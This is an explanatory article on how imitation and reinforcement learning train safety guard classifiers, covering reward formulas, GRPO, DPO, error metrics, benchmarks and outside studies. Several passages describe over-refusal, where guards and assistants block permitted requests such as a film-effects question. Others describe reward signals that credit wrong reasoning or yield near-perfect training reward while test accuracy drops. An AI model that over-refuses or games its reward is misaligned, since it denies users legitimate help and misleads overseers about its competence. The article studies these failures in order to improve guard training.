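# What reinforcement learning adds beyond imitation for safety policy classifiers

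## Safety classifiers and the two ways of training them

A safety policy classifier is a model that checks content or conduct against a written set of rules, the safety policy, and labels it safe or unsafe. It may check a message to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, or the steps an AI agent takes for a user. Companies use these classifiers to supplement their main model's own safety training. A model that only does this kind of classification is called a guard model. Most recent guard models are language models, usually much smaller than the ones they screen.

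Developers often train a guard model in two stages. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given outputs, such as correct labels or a stronger model's written judgments. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own outputs and receives a reward for each one, typically based on whether the verdict matches the correct label.

### What a guard model receives and returns

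The guard model in *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes a list of safety rules and either a user's prompt alone or a prompt with the assistant's response. It labels the content safe or unsafe, names the category of rule that the content breaks ("not applicable" if safe) and gives a short explanation. The surrounding system blocks prompts labelled unsafe and sends a refusal. It discards responses labelled unsafe and generates new ones.

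Only some safety classifiers take the policy as an input. In the traditional design, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, developers collect thousands of examples labelled under a fixed policy, and the classifier must infer the rules from the labels alone. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take both the policy and the content as input, so a developer can change the rules without retraining.

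That flexibility matters because the same conduct can be fine in one application and forbidden in another. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a guard for agents that reads a policy of up to 100 rules and a record of what the agent did, then returns the identifier of every broken rule. Small differences in a rule's wording can change the result. For example, if a tool call fails, the agent may have broken a rule against attempting the operation but not a rule against completing it.

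Guards also differ in when they output the label. Alibaba-AAIG's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) gives a direct verdict, with the decision in the first token it generates and an explanation afterwards on demand. The GSPR model gives a reasoned verdict, generating its reasoning first and the label last. A language model generates text from left to right, so the reasoning can affect the label only if it comes first.

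A safety classifier for an agent has to run between steps. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a guard for agents that operate a phone. Before each action takes effect, the guard receives the user's request, the current screen, the proposed action, up to three earlier steps and a running record of what the user has authorised. It returns two labels: "unsafe", which marks only the action that commits a violation, and "block", which may come earlier. In the paper's example, the user has authorised a money transfer, but the agent selects the wrong recipient at step 6 and confirms the payment at step 9. Only the confirmation is unsafe, but the guard may block from step 6 onwards.

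A guard's verdict can also be used to advise the assistant instead of blocking the request. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) put the guard's label and explanation before the user's prompt, so the assistant sees the warning when it answers. They argue that with hard blocking, a cautious guard overrides the assistant's own rules and stops requests that those rules permit. Blocking or refusing a request that the policy allows is called over-refusal, and it is one of the two kinds of error a guard can make.

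### The usual order of training

Training starts from a pretrained language model, usually one that already follows instructions. Imitation comes next. In its simplest form, it uses only labels, and the model learns to output "safe" or "unsafe" when given the policy and the content.

The richer form is reasoning distillation, in which the target also contains a stronger model's written reasoning. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) used DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, as the teacher. They gave it the safety categories, the conversation and the correct label, and told it to reason about why that label applied. They read 100 of the results and found repetition, overlong reasoning and explicit references to the supplied label, so they filtered the texts and regenerated the bad ones. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter student model to imitate the resulting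 texts. Unlike the teacher, the student must later reach the correct label without being given it.

Many developers mix the two forms. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) included reasoning in a third of its imitation examples and only labels in the rest, which produced a single guard that can label content with or without reasoning.

In the RL stage, which follows imitation, the model samples several complete outputs, or rollouts, for the same input, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Most guard-model work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the others for the same input. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs and requires no sampling during training.

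The balance between the stages varies widely. Hoover and colleagues used about 80,000 examples for imitation and 11,000 for GRPO. Li and colleagues, by contrast, used only 1,383 examples for imitation, enough to teach the output format and a basic way of reasoning before RL. Such a short opening stage is called a cold start. *RePolicy* (2026), an agent guard that selects the relevant policy and then applies it, also has one.

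The source of the reward varies as well. Li and colleagues used a fixed rule to compare the verdict with an existing dataset label. Huang and colleagues used another language model to check whether the label was right and the explanation fit it. Zhang and colleagues built 32 phone applications that record the effect of every action, so their reward depended on whether a violation actually took place. OpenAI rewarded its internal classifier, Safety Reasoner, for matching the judgments of human experts.

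### One request under both kinds of training

In a short example policy, Rule 1 forbids help with injuring people or destroying property, and Rule 2 forbids instructions for making a working explosive. An exception allows help with depicting violence in films, games and books. A user asks, "How should I blow up the fake hospital in my film?"

The request is adapted from XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Real assistants have refused the original. The correct label under this policy is safe, because the user wants to stage a scene and has not asked for a recipe. A response that included a recipe would break rule 2, which is one reason to check prompts and responses separately. If a school added a third rule against any discussion of explosives or pyrotechnics, the same request would become unsafe.

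For label-only imitation, the target is the single word "safe". For reasoning distillation, it might be this:

> The user wants to stage an explosion for a film. Rule 1 covers real destruction, and the exception allows violence in films. The user does not ask how to make an explosive, so rule 2 does not apply. Label: safe. Category: not applicable.

Imitation trains the model to produce this text token by token, whereas an RL reward contains no text to copy. Li and colleagues give one point for the right label and one for the right category, take a weighted average of the two, and set the reward to zero if the output breaks the required format. With equal weights, four well-formatted rollouts for the film request could score as follows.

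| Rollout | Reasoning | Label | Category | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Applies the film exception | safe | not applicable | 1 |
| B | Reacts to "blow up" and "hospital" | unsafe | violence | 0 |
| C | Applies the exception but still names a category | safe | violence | 0.5 |
| D | Mistakes the film for a video game | safe | not applicable | 1 |

The average is 0.625, so GRPO makes A and D more likely and B and C less likely. Rollout D gets the full reward even though its reasoning is wrong. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their reward, which scores the verdict and the output's structure but not whether the explanation is true.

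### Counting the errors

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 requests, of which 100 break the policy, and a guard model gives these results:

| | Guard returns "unsafe" | Guard returns "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request breaks the policy | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Request is allowed | 40 | 860 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged requests that break the policy, here 80 of 120, or 66.7%. Recall is the share of violations that the guard catches, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of allowed requests that the guard flags, 40 of 900, or 4.4%. The film request would be one of those 40 if the guard blocked it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.667 × 0.80 / (0.667 + 0.80) = 72.7%. Papers on guard models usually report F1 with "unsafe" as the class to detect.

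Accuracy here is 94%, but a guard that returned "safe" every time would reach 90%. Accuracy is even more misleading in real traffic. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found self-harm content in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, so a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.96% accurate on that category.

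F1 combines precision and recall into one score, so it does not show which kind of error a guard makes. On a benchmark of real chatbot queries, *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports precision of 84.3% and recall of 11.7% for OpenAI's moderation service, an F1 of 20.6%. HateBERT, a hate-speech model, had precision of 6.3% and recall of 77.3%, an F1 of 11.6%. OpenAI's service missed most of the toxic messages, while most of the messages HateBERT flagged were false alarms. The AdaGuard experiments include a more extreme case, in which an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had 100% precision but 2.25% recall on Hoover and colleagues' test of custom policies. Those figures correspond to 6 violations caught out of 267.

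F1 also depends on the proportion of violations in the test set. If the guard in the table above kept the same recall and false positive rate on a set that was half violations, its precision would rise to about 95% and its F1 to about 87%. F1 scores from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

### The recurring benchmarks

Six public datasets supply most of the published scores:

- WildGuardTest is built from 1,725 prompt-and-response pairs, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), which Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, had three people label for harm in the prompt, harm in the response and refusal.
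- XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, consists of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast; Rao and colleagues later added model responses to it.
- ToxicChat contains 10,166 queries that users typed into a public chatbot demo, about 7% of them toxic.
- Aegis 2.0 has 34,248 samples, 1,984 of them for testing, which Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis2.0*, sorted into 12 core and 9 finer risk categories.
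- OpenAI Moderation is the dataset that Markov and colleagues released, with web text and model-generated text labelled for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment.
- *BeaverTails* (2023) offers more than 300,000 examples in 14 harm categories and mainly serves to test the classification of responses.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports F1 on the OpenAI Moderation set and ToxicChat, and guard models from late 2026 are still scored on Aegis 2.0, WildGuardTest and ToxicChat.

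A verdict counts as correct on these tests if it matches a human label or, in some cases, a label from another model. But people disagree about how to label this material. Annotators for Aegis 2.0 agreed about 74% of the time. On WildGuardTest, agreement on harmful prompts was 0.55 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Definitions of "unsafe" also differ between datasets, and a guard can learn its training dataset's definition along with the general task. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports results for one guard design trained separately on different datasets. On the ToxicChat test, the version trained on ToxicChat's training data scored an F1 of 83.7%, and the version trained on Aegis 2.0 scored 70.4%. Part of a high score may therefore come from learning the kinds of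 text in one dataset and how they were labelled.

### The question

After a classifier has been trained by imitation, does RL improve its decisions on new cases, or only its score on whatever was rewarded?

Rewarding the correct verdict on the film request may teach the model to apply the exception for fiction, in which case it will also pass a question about fake blood for a stage play. Or it may teach the model that prompts containing the word "film" tend to be safe. Both models would get the same reward during training, but the second would let through a user who wants a real bomb and mentions a film.

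Huang and colleagues observed a version of this. When the harmless examples in their RL data resembled those from the imitation stage, the model reached a nearly perfect training reward, but its accuracy on harmless test inputs fell. To fix this, they included some harmless datasets in the RL stage that the model had not been trained on during imitation.

A better test score after RL does not show that the reward caused the improvement, because the RL stage usually adds data and computation that further imitation training might also have used. Isolating the effect of the reward requires comparing SFT and RL models that share the same base model, data and output format and receive roughly the same training effort.

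## What the imitation loss and the reward each teach

In such a comparison, a reward adds no information beyond the label if the guard model outputs only a label. It can add something if the model writes out reasoning first, because imitation and reward then train different things. Both results follow from the training formulas.

In those formulas, x is the guard's input (the safety policy and the content), y is the label, and t is any reasoning that precedes the label. P(y | x) is the probability that the model outputs y given x. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. Training takes many small steps along gradients.

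### The imitation loss

For a direct verdict, Hoover and colleagues minimise this loss, averaged over the training set:

loss = −log P(y | x)

The loss is 0.11 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 3.0 when that probability is 0.05, so confident mistakes dominate the total loss.

Reasoning distillation puts the teacher's text into the same formula:

loss = −log P(t, y | x) = −log P(t | x) − log P(y | x, t)

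The first term is a sum over the tokens of the reasoning. In the example target for the film request, the label is one word out of 43, so most of the loss measures how well the model predicts the teacher's wording. The second term concerns the label, but only given the teacher's reasoning, which usually makes the label obvious. A deployed guard has to reach a label from its own reasoning, and this loss doesn't measure how often that label is correct.

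### Expected reward

*RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trains a guard by RL alone. The objective is the average reward R(t, y) over inputs and rollouts. R combines a point for the required format with a point for the correct label.

No gradient passes through the reward itself, because R only arrives once the text is finished. The standard way round this is an identity from 1992 called REINFORCE, which Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, use as their starting point:

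∇(expected reward) = average over rollouts of R × ∇log P(t, y | x)

The factor ∇log P(t, y | x) is the gradient imitation would use if the rollout were a training target. An RL update is therefore an imitation update on text the model wrote itself, multiplied by a score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, expresses SFT, DPO and GRPO in one formula. In that formula, the methods differ in where the text comes from and in the coefficient on its gradient, which is always 1 for SFT.

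A reward can also score any property of a finished output that a program can check. Li and colleagues found that their guard model switched languages, repeated itself and rambled after its reasoning had ended. They made the format score depend on whether the output used a single language and had no repeated phrases, and they halved the score when the whole output was at least 2.5 times as long as the reasoning.

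### GRPO and its two corrections

GRPO turns its comparison between the rollouts for one input into a number, the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a guard samples eight rollouts for the film request, and six end in the correct label. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73. The two wrong rollouts together count as much as the six correct ones.

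*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed dropping the division because it biases the optimisation. Li and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues only subtract the mean, while Hoover and colleagues also divide. For groups of eight, the advantages are as follows.

| Correct rollouts | Correct, with division | Wrong, with division | Correct, without | Wrong, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
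| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | none |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 | −0.88 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 | −0.13 |
| 0 | none | 0 | none | 0 |

The first and last rows matter most because when all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group gives no signal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the probability of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's chance of being correct on that input and G is the group size. At G = 8 this is 10% for p = 0.75, 66% for p = 0.95 and 92% for p = 0.99. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal on a set of 215,608 maths problems with recorded solve rates. The share will be larger for a guard that already classifies most of its training data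 correctly after imitation.

The imitation loss is largest on an input that the model always gets wrong, whereas GRPO gets no training signal from that input's group of rollouts. When all eight labels are correct but the named categories differ, Li and colleagues' graded reward still separates the rollouts, but only by category.

The other correction is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model after imitation training. GRPO subtracts β × KL from its objective, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's output probabilities are from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04 and 64 rollouts per question. GRPO also clips each update, so once a token's probability has risen or fallen by a set ratio since the rollouts were sampled, changing it further in the favoured direction doesn't increase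 the objective.

### DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from the known solution to maximising reward under a KL penalty. Writing P₀ for the reference model, the best possible model satisfies

P(output | x) ∝ P₀(output | x) × exp(R / β)

They turned this around, so that the ratio P / P₀ stands in for the reward, and obtained a loss on pairs of a better and a worse output:

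loss = −log σ( β × [log P(better)/P₀(better) − log P(worse)/P₀(worse)] )

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each step raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one. At the start the model equals the reference model, so every pair has the same weight. The weight then shrinks for pairs the model has learned to order correctly and grows for pairs it orders wrongly.

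A guard model's own rollouts can supply the pairs for DPO. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) sampled three outputs per training item after an imitation stage. They used items with one or two correct outputs for DPO, pairing each preferred correct output with an incorrect one, and skipped items that were correct all three times. They returned items that were wrong all three times to imitation with written reasoning, because the model had produced no correct output to prefer. GRPO also can't learn from an item when every sampled output is wrong.

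### When the output is only a label

Suppose the guard gives a direct verdict, and let p be the probability it assigns to the correct label.

SFT maximises log p, whose gradient is ∇p / p. Plain reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is p and its gradient is ∇p. GRPO divides this gradient by the reward's standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), which gives ∇p / √(p(1 − p)). Davis and Recht show that this is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p.

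All three methods push in the direction ∇p, and only the weight on each training item differs:

| Probability of the correct label | SFT, 1/p | Plain reward | GRPO with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1 | 4.6 |

The update sizes in the GRPO column apply to large groups. Bay and Yearick calculate that with eight rollouts per group and p = 0.05, the average update is only 54% as large, because most groups contain no correct rollout.

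These weights multiply ∇p, which is small when p is near 0 or 1. The size of the update is easier to see in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), the scale on which a classifier adds up evidence. The gradient with respect to the log-odds is 1 − p for SFT, p(1 − p) for plain reward and √(p(1 − p)) for GRPO. At p = 0.05, these are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.22, so SFT corrects a confident mistake about twenty times as strongly as plain reward does. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives the same factors for RL and notes that GRPO gives less weight to both very hard and very easy inputs.

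The RL methods also use no information that SFT lacks. The reward comes from comparing a sampled label with the correct label, which SFT already trains on. With two labels, a reward of 0 for "safe" means the correct label is "unsafe", which is already in the dataset. With more labels, a reward of 0 rules out only the sampled label, so it gives less information than the dataset. Sampling only adds noise to p, which the model can compute exactly. A reward that penalized missed violations more than false alarms would shift the balance of errors, but so would an imitation loss with the same weights.

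*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the bare-label case on ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, using the same type of network for each objective. Ordinary supervised training improved steadily, but plain reward barely improved on its low starting accuracy, even with a very large number of samples per image. ImageNet is especially hard for plain reward because it has a thousand classes, so an untrained network almost never guesses correctly. A guard that chooses between two labels starts at p = 0.5 or better, so the disadvantage of plain reward should be much smaller. The disadvantage could return for a guard that has to name every broken rule in a list of 100.

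In a less extreme case, the two methods perform about equally well. *SanSi* (2026) trained a model that chooses directly among given options, using either a supervised loss or RL with a reward that also depended on the probability the model gave to its choice. Over three training runs, accuracy was 71.6%, 71.7% and 71.7% with RL, and 71.3%, 72.6% and 72.0% with the supervised loss.

Davis and Recht also argue that none of these weightings is best in general. A sufficiently flexible model has the same optimum under all of them, with p = 1 on every item. The weighting matters when the model is not flexible enough to reach p = 1 on every item, or when training stops early. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard classification losses, where the better one depends on the task. On four sets of competition maths problems, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model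 Generations* (2025) found average single-attempt accuracy of 23.40% for GRPO with the division and 23.50% without it.

### When the model reasons first

With a reasoned verdict, the probability of the correct label is a sum over every piece of reasoning that could lead to it:

P(correct label | x) = sum of P(t, correct label | x) over all t

Expected reward raises this whole sum. Reasoning distillation raises one term in it, the teacher's text.

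Suppose the guard can reason about the film request in three ways, each treated as a single choice. The teacher's text uses the first.

| Reasoning | Label | Probability now | Push from imitation | Push from reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the film exception | safe | 0.1 | +0.90 | +0.04 |
| Finds that no rule covers staging a scene | safe | 0.5 | −0.50 | +0.20 |
| Reacts to "blow up" and "hospital" | unsafe | 0.4 | −0.40 | −0.24 |

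The pushes are the gradients on each option's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The learning rate sets their overall size, so the useful comparison is between their signs. Imitation lowers the score of the second line of reasoning, which gives the correct label, even more than that of the third, which gives the wrong one. Reward raises the scores of both lines of reasoning that reach "safe" and lowers only the third. Real texts share words and ideas, so training on the teacher's text may also make similar reasoning more likely, and the conflict between imitation and reward is milder than it looks in the table.

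RL can use extra information because it attaches labels to the model's own reasoning. These labels show which of the model's habits lead to wrong verdicts, and a teacher's text contains no examples of those habits. The difference comes from whose text the model trains on, not from whether the objective is p or log p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves that the gradient of log p, where p is now the whole sum, is the average imitation gradient over the model's correct rollouts. A developer could therefore train on the same sum without GRPO by sampling outputs, keeping the correct ones and fine-tuning on them. Davis and Recht analyse this procedure, called rejection sampling, and find that its objective is close to log p.

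Unlike reinforcement learning, imitation can supply reasoning the model would never produce itself. If the guard fails to account for the policy's film exception, all its rollouts may end in "unsafe", and reweighting them will not help, whereas the teacher's text contains the missing step. Davis and Recht state more generally that these reinforcement learning algorithms cannot make progress when neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers.

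On a single input, reward also doesn't favour good reasoning over bad if both reach the same label. In Rafailov and colleagues' formula, the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs with the same reward stays as it was in the reference model. A preference for sound reasoning can only come from training on many inputs, if sound reasoning reaches the correct label more often than unsound reasoning does. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves that under this condition GRPO makes sound reasoning more likely, by an amount that depends on the gap between the two success rates. The gap is narrower for a guard with two labels than in maths, because bad reasoning can often reach the right label by accident but seldom reaches the right number. The reward is therefore a weaker guide to the quality of the guard's reasoning.

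### Confidence on disputed items

The two objectives also lead to different levels of confidence. Suppose 70% of annotators call an item unsafe, and let q be the probability that the guard assigns to "unsafe". If each training label comes from a randomly chosen annotator, the expected log loss is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

This is smallest at q = 0.7. The expected accuracy reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

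This is a straight line that keeps rising until q = 1.

| Probability given to "unsafe" | Expected log loss | Expected accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.70 |

Most safety datasets store one label per item, often a majority vote. A model that memorised the item would then go to q = 1 under log loss too. But the same argument holds for groups of items that the model cannot tell apart. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, uses a case in which 70% of a group of similar problems have answer A and 30% have answer B. Accuracy reward is highest when the model always answers A. Fan traces this to an identity:

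accuracy reward = ½ × Brier score + ½ × (sum of squared answer probabilities)

The Brier score, in the form used here, is highest when the stated probabilities match the true proportions. The other term, which Fan calls the sharpening term, does not depend on the correct answer and grows whenever the model concentrates probability on one answer.

The KL penalty can limit the guard's overconfidence, but it does little at the β of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*. If the reference model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.7, and the expected rewards are 0.7 for "unsafe" and 0.3 for "safe", Rafailov and colleagues' formula multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by exp(0.4 / β). The optimal q is then 0.78 with β = 1 and above 0.9999 with β = 0.04, though training may stop well before reaching that optimum.

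The accuracy reward causes this, and a different reward can prevent it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has models give a confidence with each answer and adds a score for that confidence to the reward. It proves that the best stated confidence equals the true probability of being correct exactly when the score is a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. *SanSi* subtracts from the reward the probability that the model gave to its sampled answer. On the disputed item at q = 0.7, "unsafe" then earns 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 on average and "safe" earns 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so the reward no longer pushes q higher.

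GRPO's division by the group standard deviation can undermine such a reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds that the division pushes predictions of uncertain outcomes towards overconfidence, while GRPO without it stays roughly unbiased. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training models to forecast events, also finds that the division distorts the target, but shows that it can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes.

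### What experiments should find

For guards that give direct verdicts, SFT and RL on the same labels should reach nearly the same accuracy. If RL does much better, the SFT model probably had too little training or badly chosen settings, or the RL stage had extra data. RL should learn more slowly when it starts from a model that is often confidently wrong.

RL could improve a classifier that reasons before giving its verdict, and the formulas show where to look for the gain. Before RL begins, an experimenter can sample eight rollouts per training item and sort the items by the number correct. The direct signal comes from items with both correct and incorrect rollouts. Items that were wrong all eight times can improve only through what the model learns on other items, and imitating a teacher's reasoning should help more than RL on those items.

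The comparison between the GRPO model and the model that imitates a teacher would be more informative with a third model, fine-tuned on its own correct rollouts. If the third model matches the GRPO model, the benefit comes from training on the model's own text. If the GRPO model still performs better, the likely reason is the penalty on wrong rollouts.

Part of any gain from RL may be sharpening, in which the model gives its most common answer more consistently. How much of this a test measures depends on how it samples verdicts. A guard that labels every item correctly in 80% of its rollouts scores about 80% with one sampled verdict per item and nearly 100% with a majority vote over many. RL that raised the 80% to 100% would add about 20 points to the first score and almost nothing to the second. Fan measured this pattern on maths problems. After 150 GRPO steps, a small model's accuracy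 rose from 38.8% to 51.4% with one answer sampled at full randomness, but fell from 68.0% to 66.8% with a majority vote of 16 answers. Hoover and colleagues sample their guard's verdicts with moderate randomness unless a model's documentation recommends other settings, so scores obtained this way can include some sharpening. Reporting majority-vote accuracy alongside single-verdict accuracy would separate sharpening from other gains.

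Finally, a guard trained on accuracy reward should become more confident on disputed items without becoming more accurate on them. Moving q from 0.7 to 1 doesn't change the most likely label, so an F1 score based on that label wouldn't change either. Detecting the shift would require a calibration test.

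## Imitation and reinforcement learning compared outside safety

Developers who add RL to a guard model often expect the model to handle new cases better than it would with imitation alone. Much of the evidence for this comes from puzzles, maths and image tasks, where a program can check every answer exactly.

### Two games with changed rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. In a card game, the model receives four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's value once and equals 24. In a navigation task, it follows written directions through city streets, choosing one action at a time. Each task has a text version and a version with images.

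The prompt states the rules, which the researchers changed for the test. The cards J, Q and K all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The navigation model learned to answer with compass directions, then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. After a shared imitation stage, one copy of the model continued with SFT on expert answers and another with RL, both using the same amount of computation.

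| Test under the changed rules | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card-game figures are shares of hands solved, and the navigation figures are shares of correct single steps. RL improved every score, but most of the gap between RL and SFT in each row comes from the SFT model getting worse. That decline accounts for 65% of the gap in the card game with images and 88% in text navigation. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that this kind of SFT harms the model than that RL teaches it new rules.

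RL helped more when the images changed and the rules stayed the same. RL training on New York streets raised a model's score on routes in cities around the world from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. That benchmark has only 18 routes, so the scores correspond to 3, 14 and 2 routes.

The RL gains in the card game also depended on repeated attempts. After a wrong answer, the model received feedback on the error from a checking program and tried again. A hand counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts at a fixed computing budget, the gain under the new card rule was 5.99 points with ten attempts, 2.99 with five and 0.48 with one. The one-attempt result is the closest match to a guard, which gives one verdict and gets no feedback.

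RL still needed SFT first. Without it, every RL run on the card game failed because the base model wrote such long, rambling answers that the program could not extract an equation to score. Too much SFT was also a problem, since RL could not restore the ability lost by a navigation model that had overfitted to the old rules and scored below 1% under the new ones.

### Varied prompts and reasoning in the targets

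In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card game experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They suspected that SFT had failed because the rules in the training prompts never changed, so the model learned to ignore them.

To check this, they told the Sokoban models to answer with numbers (1 for up, 2 for down) but scored them on the old words. Trained on answers alone, Qwen succeeded 93% of the time and Llama 90%. When the scoring required numbers, both got 0%. The models could still solve the puzzle but no longer followed the instruction.

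The fix was to give the four moves new random names in every training example. Harder puzzles needed something else, namely written reasoning in the targets. These are the success rates for Qwen:

| Training | Original puzzle | Moves renamed with arbitrary symbols | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 84% | 9% |
| SFT with reasoning | 100% | 22% | 28% |
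| SFT with reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| RL after a short SFT stage | 90% | 55% | 10% |

The last two rows are weaker evidence against RL than they look. The reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same tasks, so the best SFT model was imitating an RL-trained model. The RL baseline was also poor in places, solving only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles with Llama. Lin and colleagues also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests themselves. The result for varied prompts with plain answers is stronger evidence, because those answers came from a search algorithm.

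Chu and colleagues had also tried adding variety, by running SFT on attempts that included mistakes and the checker's messages, but performance under the new rule still fell. This doesn't contradict the Sokoban result, because they varied the attempts and kept the rule fixed.

Short training can also make SFT look worse than it is. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on 20,480 maths problems with long worked reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model had improved at maths but gained little elsewhere, and some scores had dropped. After eight passes, its score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%, and its coding score from 37.5% to 55.1%.

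Part of that improvement came from repetition. With 640 training updates each, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science questions, and one pass over the full set gave 46.8%. A comparison that stops SFT after one pass may therefore show an advantage for RL that longer SFT would have removed.

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same questions for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, but they caution that total computation differed and that GRPO is sensitive to its settings. The SFT model also had access to more information, since a 32-billion-parameter teacher had written its targets. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data gained little or got worse, so guard models, which are often small, may not benefit either.

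### Which examples the model learns from

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the gap in generalization to the choice of training examples. GRPO in effect skips examples whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, while SFT trains on every example.

They tested the idea on models that take images and text. For each training item, they sampled eight answers and called the item easy if all were correct, hard if none were, and medium otherwise. Then they ran SFT separately on equal-sized sets of easy, medium and hard items.

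With a 7-billion-parameter model, the medium and hard sets each raised the score on ordinary photographs by about 7 points. On artistic renditions of the same objects, the medium set raised the score by 1.35 points, while the hard set lowered it by 14.07.

In the main comparison, the models learned either to name the object in a picture or to locate an object from a description. The table gives average accuracy on four test sets that differ from the training data.

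| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on everything | 56.50% | 57.62% |
| GRPO on everything | 58.31% | 59.48% |
| SFT on medium items | 59.02% | 60.41% |
| SFT on easy and medium items | 59.44% | 62.10% |

The result fits the formulas for direct verdicts, in which confident mistakes produce the largest SFT gradients. Lu and colleagues found that hard items produced the largest gradients throughout training. A model trained on a mix with only 5% hard items scored 3.74 points lower on the artistic renditions than one trained on a mix with none.

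The experiment shows that filtering is enough to match GRPO on average, but not that filtering is why GRPO generalises. Adding easy items improved the averages further, although GRPO learns nothing from them. When the smaller model had to locate objects, GRPO also stayed ahead of both filtered versions on both unfamiliar test sets, by 0.5 and 1.0 points.

Removing hard items also keeps the model close to where it started, because a model that sometimes gets an item right needs only a small change to get it right every time. This is a confound, and SFT on hard items with a penalty for drifting from the starting model would help separate the two explanations.

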